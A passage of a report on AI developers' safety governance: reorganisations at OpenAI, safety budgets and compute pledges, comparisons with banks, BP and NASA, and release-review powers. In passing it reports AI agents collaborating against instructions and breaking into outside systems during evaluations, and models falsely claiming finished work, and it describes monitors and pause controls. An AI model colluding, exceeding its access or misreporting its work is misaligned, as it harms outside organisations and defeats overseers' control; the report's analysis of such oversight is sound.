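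After the change, a tester's concern goes to a team leader, then to Jain, then to Glaese and then to Chen. Glaese and Chen are responsible for research as well as safety. Concerns about risks that the Preparedness Framework covers can also go to the Safety Advisory Group.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

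The Financial Times's and OpenAI's accounts overlap a good deal. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams have taken responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The work continues, and nobody seems to have lost a job over the change. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

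OpenAI's Preparedness team has also lost its leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February. Engadget understood this to be the only change to the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Scandinaro remains at OpenAI and will focus on the implications of AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

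The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people who answer to separate subject leaders still make up a team. In practice, it matters more who is responsible for considering the subjects together, because some risks cross the boundaries between them. The agents in the July incident combined skill at breaking into computers with a readiness to work together against instructions, and a cybersecurity specialist might well measure the first and leave the second to someone else. Constantin's article argued that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI could reply that Jain has it, but Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems, whereas Scandinaro was responsible only for Preparedness.

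Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, over the summer. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and the company's second-in-command also left within about a month, so the safety departures alone are weak evidence of a dispute over safety. They still make safety work harder, because after every reshuffle testers have to work out again which executive will take a finding seriously. Axios also relays a report in Wired that the teams overseeing the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation.

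### The case for integration

Chen gave two reasons for the July change. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which he said created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

His point about timing is strong, because researchers choose early on the data and rewards that shape a model's behaviour. If a reward encourages a model to claim that it has finished work when it hasn't, a safety researcher who sees the reward before training can get it changed in a day. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can ask for more training, a filter or a delay. As releases become more frequent, a review at the end also has to get shorter or delay more launches.

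Working inside research teams can also make safety staff more knowledgeable. A safety engineer who had helped set up OpenAI's July tests would have had a fair chance of noticing that the monitors weren't running, whereas someone in a separate department would first have had to learn that the tests existed.

Glaese's background also counts in favour of the change, because OpenAI put its safety teams under its head of alignment rather than a product executive. The product business reports separately to Greg Brockman, the company's president. Safety staff who report to research are therefore somewhat removed from sales targets, though they are still exposed to the pressure to build a better model than a competitor's.

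### The case for independence

Critics of merging safety staff into research teams worry mainly about what happens when safety and speed conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes an independent safety team as a counterweight to the people who make models more capable, and raises the question of who can still push back once the two jobs merge.

Suppose Glaese can't make a model both as safe and as timely as she wants. If separate executives are responsible for safety and research, they disagree in front of the chief executive, who has to choose and can later be asked to explain the choice. If Glaese is responsible for both, she settles the conflict herself, and the chief executive may receive a single recommendation that doesn't mention it. This can happen even if she cares about safety more than anyone else in the company. Her superiors will still judge her partly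 on research, where progress is easier to see, so the multitask model predicts that her safety work will suffer.

Chen's argument about speed can also support the critics. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, highlights his remark about faster training and shorter release cycles. A company that trains and releases models faster has less time to investigate each problem, so its researchers have more reason to explain problems away. That is when the company most needs a reviewer who isn't working to the same deadline.

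A separate safety department that sends its objections to senior management in writing also leaves a record that a board, an auditor or a court can examine later. When safety staff inside a research team settle a problem with colleagues in conversation, outsiders can't tell afterwards whether the team fixed it or accepted the risk.

Chen mostly worries about finding problems too late or not at all, while the critics mostly worry that the people who find them will be overruled. The Hugging Face breach involved some of both failures, the first in the missing monitors and the second in the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

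The incident is weak evidence about the July reorganisation, because the warnings of May and June came before Chen's memo. Superalignment's failure is also weak evidence against separate teams. The team had its own leaders and a chief scientist to speak for it, but Leike still thought the company was putting products first. A separate team without much influence over the rest of the company can be as easy to ignore as one researcher in a product group.

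### The other developers

Anthropic has given a research leader an oversight role. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out its safety framework. He took over from the chief technology officer. In 2025 the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, was part of the policy division under another co-founder, Jack Clark, rather than research. In the 2024 framework, Anthropic also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. This partly offsets the risk of Kaplan holding both roles, provided that staff recognise a breach and are willing to report it.

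Google DeepMind has come closer to the hybrid. In 2024 its AI Safety and Alignment organisation, led by Anca Dragan, included both researchers who studied the risks of future systems and a team that did safety training for the current commercial Gemini models. The company also had two councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led one on AGI safety. Lila Ibrahim, who as chief operating officer had commercial duties but no research of her own to defend, co-chaired the other, which reviewed projects against Google's AI principles.

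Meta went further towards placing safety staff inside other teams in late 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into its generative AI product group. The company said they would continue to work on responsible development. Under its February 2025 safety framework, researchers inside and outside the company assess risks, and senior decision-makers make the judgement. Meta has since rebuilt its AI division around a new laboratory, so the 2023 arrangement may no longer apply.

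In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, proposed "risk owners" for subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and loss of control. They resemble the subject leaders OpenAI now has under Jain. Risk owners can be effective if the company also gives them enough staff and authority. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Disillusioned former staff aren't a representative sample, but a company with a visible safety department could have answered the charge more easily.

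Leaders of AI research hold some of the main safety roles at several of these companies, so OpenAI's July change looks fairly ordinary. They may hold these roles partly because few people understand frontier models well enough to oversee their testing, and most of those who do are researchers. The published descriptions don't show how much power each role has, since a council that meets weekly can have the same description as one that meets twice a year.

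### Risk officers in American banks

Banks offer better data, because there are many of them and they have published information about their risk managers for decades. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks with strong, independent risk functions lost less on their worst days. It covers 72 listed American bank holding companies (firms that own banks), which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007.

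They built an index from six facts about each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
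- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six into a single score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix that best captures how the six vary together. They therefore did not have to choose the weights themselves. The outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year, which was 4.7 percent for the typical bank in the sample.

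Banks that scored higher on the index one year had lower tail risk the next. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between a middling bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with 5.4 percent lower tail risk in comparisons between banks and 13.2 percent lower in comparisons of the same bank over time. The average fall on a bad day was 4.7 percent, so reductions of this size would bring it to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

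This benefit is modest, and it may not all come from the risk function. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. The banks with the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their risk functions afterwards more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change and affects both its controls and its losses.

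Following the same bank over time removes the effect of any culture that stays constant, but not of one that changes. A bank whose managers became more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, which a change in its own managers' caution shouldn't affect. The relationship still held, although banks of similar size may share other trends that also affect risk. Another check, which allowed for past risk to influence the present score, gave the same result. But the test of that method's assumptions had a p-value of 1, which often means that such a test has too many variables to detect a problem. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole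 pattern.

Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but this did not prevent the crisis from hurting many of them badly. Over the whole period, banks had a chief risk officer in about 81 percent of the yearly observations, but the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21 percent. The study treats symbolic compliance as a serious possibility, meaning that banks may appoint risk managers to please their supervisors but leave the real power with the traders.

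The board also seems to have mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into two parts, the risk officer's relative pay accounted for most of the link with higher profits during the crisis, and the quality of the board's risk committee accounted for most of the link with lower tail risk. Neither part had a clear effect on its own when they followed each bank over the longer period.

For AI developers, the study supports giving the head of safety high rank, good pay and an attentive board. A bank whose chief risk officer was two levels below the head of trading would probably score badly on this index, and Jain is two levels below the chief research officer. But the study doesn't show where more junior staff should work, because the index would be the same whether they were on the trading floor or in another building. The study is therefore compatible with Chen's plan to place safety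 staff close to the researchers, but it fits less well with his plan to have them report to research.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A bank can check its risk estimates against trading losses every day, but an AI developer may have no past cases of the accident it most wants to prevent. The study also measures tail risk by share prices, which leaves out most harm to outsiders.

### BP after the Deepwater Horizon disaster

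BP, the oil company whose well blew out beneath Transocean's rig in 2010, tried something closer to the hybrid. That September its incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function. The function placed its own specialists in drilling projects and refineries to check work against common standards. They reported to the function, not to the local business manager. The function also audited operations and could intervene in technical work. Its head, Mark Bly, reported to Dudley.

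BP already had a central safety function before the blowout, and Bly had been running it. In 2010 the company gave it more power and put more of the function's staff where the work happened.

BP's count of "tier 1 process safety events", its most serious leaks and other releases, fell from 74 in 2010 to 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the new reporting line, because other things changed at the same time and no comparison company went through the same disaster without creating such a function. BP had fewer plants that could leak, because it was selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to pay for the disaster. In 2013 it completed the sale of two large American refineries, including Texas City, where an explosion had killed 15 workers in 2005. Regulators also tightened offshore rules, and every manager at BP had just seen how much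 damage a blowout could do.

Separate reporting lines can also cause confusion. In early 2010, BP split engineering from operations in its Gulf of Mexico drilling business. Three days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout that April, the manager responsible for the well's operations complained in an email that since the split he no longer knew what he had the authority to decide. The email doesn't prove that the split caused the accident, but a developer that reorganises its safety teams while training a new model could create similar confusion if it doesn't first settle who decides what.

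AI developers could copy the outline of BP's arrangement. A safety researcher could work with a model team every day while a head of safety outside research decided the researcher's pay and took unresolved disputes to the chief executive. The expertise behind the arrangement would be harder to copy. BP's specialists could compare a well with engineering standards that the industry had developed over decades, and show which standard a manager was ignoring. An AI safety researcher who objects to a training run has far fewer agreed standards to cite, and will often have to persuade colleagues who know the model better.

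## Budgets for money, staff and computing power

Safety specialists need money, colleagues and equipment to find out whether a worry is justified, even when they have a separate boss, as BP's did. At an AI developer, computing power is often the scarcest of these. A researcher who suspects that a model hides its reasoning may need thousands of chips for a week to check, and other staff will want those chips to serve customers or train the next model.

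A ring-fenced budget is money, staff or compute that a company may use only for a stated purpose. Without one, safety teams have to argue for resources again every time the company runs short. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give risk management appropriate resources, but the code doesn't specify an amount, so each company has to decide for itself how to allocate them.

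### Five ways to set a budget

A company can reserve a share of its research spending for safety. If the board approves 5 percent for the year, a developer that spends $4 billion on research has $200 million for safety, and the sum grows as research spending grows. A product team that overspends can't take this money, but it can ask the safety team to pay for work the product team would have done anyway. Stopping a chatbot from inventing legal cases, for example, could count as either safety or product quality.

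A share of compute works similarly, except that the person who approves it is likely to be the executive who allocates the chips. Product teams will press harder to borrow from this budget, because a team that runs out of chips in March may not be able to buy more before the autumn. The company's logs record who used which chips, but not for what purpose. Training a model to follow instructions better is alignment research, and it also improves the product. A developer could also meet its target by assigning its oldest chips to safety work.

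Headcount is easier for outsiders to understand. Department heads and the finance team approve a number of safety posts, which protects people's jobs but not their access to the computing power they need. If a product team is short of engineers before a launch, it may borrow safety staff, who are still counted as safety staff while they work on the product. A company can also raise its safety headcount immediately by retitling its content moderators or reliability engineers as safety staff.

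A team of fixed size can also fall behind its work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks a model trains on) faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge every environment that the automated checks flagged, and problems accumulated. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use.

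With a charge on each release, each model's team pays for that model's safety work. A release committee withholds approval until the team has paid for the tests, so a team that runs short has to delay the launch or spend less on something else. The team may also be tempted to call a new model a minor update to avoid the charge. The charge doesn't pay for long-term research that no single model needs. If it applies only to public releases, it also doesn't cover internal tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now has a similar rule that adds time to each release instead of a charge. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release, and it accepts that its new requirements slow releases down.

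The last method is to let safety teams ask for resources as needs arise. This suits needs that nobody could have planned for, such as a flaw that a tester finds midway through the year. But the manager who decides may also be weighing a product team's request, which probably comes with a revenue forecast. When resources are short, the manager will usually favour the product team. Just after an accident, the manager can favour safety requests instead, which gives product teams a reason to present their own wish lists as safety work.

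### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it publicly promised compute for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In the summary of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far and set a goal of solving the problem within four years. Further down, it included the four years in the promise itself, dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, and said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

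OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power, but within a year the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

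Kahn's sources were anonymous, and none of them gave an exact figure for how much compute the team received. They agreed that it was less than OpenAI had promised in public, and Jan Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start.

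The wording made the promise hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth. The words "to date" also fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If a developer's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of the original amount is 10 percent of the total after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

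In August 2024, Altman restated the pledge in a post that Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. He presented this as what the company had said in July 2023, but the purpose had become much broader. Filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice could count towards the 2024 pledge, whereas the 2023 announcement had treated such work as additional. OpenAI could therefore meet the new pledge without giving any more computing power to superintelligence research. However, the new pledge could require more computing power overall, because Altman left out the words that tied it to the compute of July 2023.

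It is unclear whether OpenAI has met either version. The company's similar-looking 20 percent estimate for monitoring is not enough to tell, because it covers only one safeguard.

### Anthropic's figures and its move of engineers

Anthropic has published figures showing that 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In research driven by AI systems, safety's share was 12 percent. One week may not be typical, and a company that chooses both the week and the definition of safety can influence the result. Anthropic's draft prospectus for a stock market listing gives no total for spending on safety research, but the company told investors that this research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

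Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and an estimated $5.93 billion or more of that went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the 6 percent share for safety in July also held for those six months and applied to all of the $5.93 billion, safety used about $360 million of compute, or 4 percent of the $8.95 billion.

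The same accounts suggest why a safety team would struggle to win compute case by case. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. It also said customers wanted more compute than it had. Moving a dollar of compute from customers to safety could therefore cost several dollars in sales. Taking it from training would not reduce sales that quarter but might delay the next model.

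Anthropic has moved staff to protective work on a large scale without permanently reserving resources for it. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic disclosed the move at the end of August, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most teams had returned to their usual work by then.

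The episode is good evidence that a developer can shift resources quickly when its leaders want to. Exit criteria are a useful substitute for ring-fenced resources, because they tie the end of the effort to results instead of a date. But the leaders had to recognise the danger first. Anthropic admitted that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models gained unauthorised access. The figure of 150 shouldn't be treated as the number of safety staff, since reliability work mostly means keeping the service running for customers.

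Safety projects can also lose resources to one another. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, included early research into extreme security measures such as isolated networks. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for broader security improvements that it thought would do more good. By October it considered the postponed work broadly complete. The company could have moved these resources even if they had been ring-fenced for security as a whole, but not if they had been ring-fenced for that one project.

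Anthropic describes the public goals as a "forcing function" that gets departments with different managers to work together. A public deadline may well have that effect, but the company can change the deadline, as it did here.

### Proposals for a fixed share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It describes this share as comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. As evidence that safety is neglected, it cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

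Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of compute, not money, but it is far below a third. The gap might shrink under Bengio and colleagues' broad definition of safety work, which includes reducing bias and making models behave predictably in new situations. Customers pay for predictable models, so a company could reach a third partly by counting product work as safety work. The paper doesn't propose a legal minimum for safety spending.

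AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that the US government require each frontier developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research, starting at around 5 percent and rising to perhaps 25 percent. Developers could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations. Auditors with extensive access to each developer would check how it used its compute.

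The proposal uses publication to discourage companies from relabelling capability research, which makes models more able, as safety research. A regulator would find it very hard to tell the two apart because many projects are both, so auditors would mainly check whether the company had published its results and code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost of research that benefits its competitors. However, the company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and may then learn less about its real models. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, and would start with a required share of compute so low that companies would do little harm even if they spent all of it on capabilities.

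The fuller version would also reserve 70 percent of compute for outside customers. With 25 percent for safety, this leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. In its projections, AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research, even with publication, would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. Anthropic would have to change a lot to comply, since at most 27 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to serving paying customers.

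The think tank IFP suggests incentives instead of a fixed minimum. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, the incentives would encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety research or to wider use of existing AI.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out whether a developer should take compute from customers or from capability research if a law requires it to use more for safety. Gan's model starts with a developer that devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. This developer would take 18 months to get from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

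If a regulator doubled the share of compute used for safety to 10 percent, the developer could take the extra compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers would cut their compute by a ninth and keep capability research on schedule. If it came from capability research, that research would lose a tenth of its compute. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the research would slow by only about 5 percent and take roughly 18 days longer. The delay would give safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it would also leave dangerous AI models in use for longer and make customers wait for better ones.

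Whether compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research depends largely on how much compute customers would get once the safety research was finished. In Gan's main case, it should come from customers if they would then receive more than 63.5 percent of all compute. Below that share, customers gain less from finishing sooner, and capability research should give up compute too. Gan calculates that capability research would be the better source at a company with spending like Anthropic's. These results rest on assumptions about the future, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so they are more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for setting a number. Gan also finds that a constant share for safety research does almost as well as one adjusted to what researchers later learn, unless safety research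 itself speeds up capabilities. This supports a simple fixed share, provided that somebody can prevent other work from being relabelled as safety research.

### How much safety a developer will buy

Raising a safety budget makes people safer only if the company spends the money well. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when it is reasonable to assume that it will. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either find measures that reduce risk as much with less loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

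Suppose a developer will accept a 6 percent slowdown. Monitoring all its internal agents slows it by 2 percent and removes six units of risk. Isolating its training systems slows it by 4 percent and also removes six units. Writing a long public report on each model slows it by 1 percent and removes half a unit. The developer will choose monitoring and isolation. If a researcher finds a way to halve the slowdown from isolation, the developer can use the 2 percent this frees for another measure.

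Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer that the model fits. The first agrees with the safety advocate about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The second cares less about those risks but will make some concessions, for instance to valued employees who might otherwise leave. The model works well for the second kind if the employees can choose the concessions, because they know the company and can check that it keeps its promises.

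It fails when the company is trying to satisfy people with different beliefs about safety, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. If they mainly notice public reports, the developer in the example may write the report and put nothing into other safety measures, and more outside pressure could then lead only to a longer report. Redwood Research concludes that in such cases advocates should push for particular measures that are easy to explain and verify, even if others would reduce risk with fewer resources.

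Compulsory budgets have a serious problem, since a legal minimum makes companies spend money to satisfy a regulator. A law that limited risk directly would let each company find the cheapest way to comply. AI Futures Project favours such a limit in the long run, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. Redwood Research doubts that this would work, because it expects developers to impose risks so high that no government would knowingly permit them. It therefore thinks a company could stay under a legal limit only if the assessment were wrong. A spending minimum is cruder, but auditors can check it without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

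Outside funding may replace money that a developer would have spent anyway. For example, a company might want $100 million of research on monitoring its agents because another breach would be expensive. If a charity pays for $30 million of research that the company can use, the company may cut its own spending to $70 million, leaving the total unchanged. Preventing small accidents could also reduce safety spending if those accidents would have frightened companies into spending more. OpenAI, for instance, moved staff to security and alignment after the Hugging Face breach.

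Outsiders' work is most likely to displace a developer's own spending when it protects the company's sales. Displacement should matter much less for work that no developer has a commercial reason to fund, such as finding ways to verify an international treaty. The argument about accidents is also weaker than the one about money, because an accident harms people and companies may learn the wrong lesson from it. There is no good measurement of how much AI developers cut their own spending when outsiders pay.

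Redwood Research's model implies a better outcome from cheap outside research, because it assumes that a developer has a fixed amount to give up and will use any saving to increase safety. The displacement argument assumes that the developer wants a fixed level of safety and will put the saving into its products. A ring-fenced budget makes the first outcome more likely, since the company can't spend the saving on anything else. For the same reason, a developer's charitable giving should not be counted as part of its safety budget. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI pledged $1 billion in grants in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), but the money was for causes such as health research and easing AI's effects on jobs, and does not guarantee compute for OpenAI's own testers.

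### Safety funding at NASA

The American space agency NASA is a test case for separate funding. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

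That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle programme depended largely on the programme for their money, which weakened them as independent advisers. The programme's managers also had to control costs and meet a launch schedule for the International Space Station. Safety staff could do little detailed analysis of their own. They could either approve the engineers' conclusions or challenge them in meetings where the engineers nearly always had more information. During Columbia's flight, safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but raised little objection.

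The managers of a programme that funds its own safety checks can weaken those checks without overruling anyone, by not paying for analyses that might produce unwelcome findings. An AI developer creates the same problem when the team testing a model has to ask that model's managers for computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had to ask research executives for chips, though its position was somewhat different because it did long-term research rather than checking particular models.

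The board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the shuttle's costs or schedule. This authority would set technical standards and would alone decide on exceptions to them. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety organisation.

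After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but it mostly handled policy and advice and did not run the safety work itself. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended central funding for NASA's safety organisations. In 2003 the Columbia board found that they still depended on programme money, which makes NASA a good example of symbolic compliance.

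Separate funding might not have saved the space shuttle Columbia. Shuttles had lost foam on many earlier flights and returned safely, and managers had come to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. Safety staff with their own budget might have shared that belief. They could also have paid for an independent analysis of the wing, but if it had found serious damage, a manager would still have had to be willing to act on it.

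After the accident, NASA set up a centre of engineers with their own budget who could investigate problems independently, and gave technical staff more authority over standards. The shuttles flew 22 more missions before they retired in 2011, all without a fatal accident. These flights are weak evidence that the new funding arrangements made the shuttle safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe missions in a row was about two in three. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so any improvement may have come from those changes.

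## Who can stop a training run or a release

A safety team with plenty of money and compute can show that a model is dangerous, but whether it can stop the release depends on its power. If it can only advise, the decision-maker may ignore it. A team with the power to delay can hold the work back until the model passes a test, while one with the power to forbid can stop the work whatever the test shows.

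Companies tend to call all of these "safety review", but they can lead to very different results. In the earlier example of a model that deletes users' files, a tester who can only advise writes a memo, and the launch may go ahead anyway. A tester who can delay the launch makes it wait until the model deletes files in fewer than, say, one task in 10,000. But somebody else may be able to relax that limit to one in 1,000, or retrain the model until it passes the test even though it still tends to delete files. If the tester can forbid the launch, the people who want it have to persuade or replace the tester.

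### OpenAI's procedure

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff run automated tests with preset warning levels on a model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Since the July 2026 reorganisation, the subject leaders under Saachi Jain have probably been responsible for this work.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of company leaders that oversees the framework. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, asks for more evidence, or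 finds the protections inadequate and suggests changes.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". Above management, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. (OpenAI's terms with two state attorneys general also cover that committee's power to halt a release.)

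OpenAI promises to document the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and the company publishes some of the results for major releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, adds a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is useful because a later reader can check whether any of them have occurred. For example, if the company accepted a risk on the assumption that monitors would be running, and they weren't, the justification has failed.

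The Safety Advisory Group can therefore only advise, and it isn't very independent. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI didn't identify the members when it published the framework, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, from April 2025. Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group at the time, has since left the company.

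The framework also says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No member of the safety staff can enforce this rule. Management decides whether a model has reached the level, whether the safeguards are good enough and, subject to the board, whether to change the rule.

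Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has given safety staff more power to delay models. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees may use it. A model must also pass safety reviews before internal use and before release. But OpenAI wrote in November only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, so a model could presumably pass without the group's review.

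OpenAI also lets its staff stop work that is already running. When monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). IT之家 reported that a system called the Control Room can then stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of the instruction. This control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built one into its experiment.

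### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave one person in charge of safety more formal power than anyone has under OpenAI's policy. The 2025 version kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff compiled a report on a model's abilities, and the officer and the chief executive together decided whether the model had stayed below the danger thresholds and whether to deploy it. Before deploying it, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

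If the officer and the chief executive both had to agree to a release, either could block it. The value of the officer's veto depended on who held the post. A chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss a co-founder like Jared Kaplan than an ordinary head of department, but Kaplan also had his own research to protect.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. The new version relies on Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all the company's deployed models and give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each report covers the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic's models add given that other companies' models already exist.

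A company can always argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor is about to release something similar. When Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on that argument, its board and the Trust must both approve. OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. The board doesn't have to approve the change in advance.

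Anthropic has since given the Trust more control over the evidence. From April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). An outside review could embarrass managers who want to release a model, but the right to request one does not allow the Trust to forbid the release.

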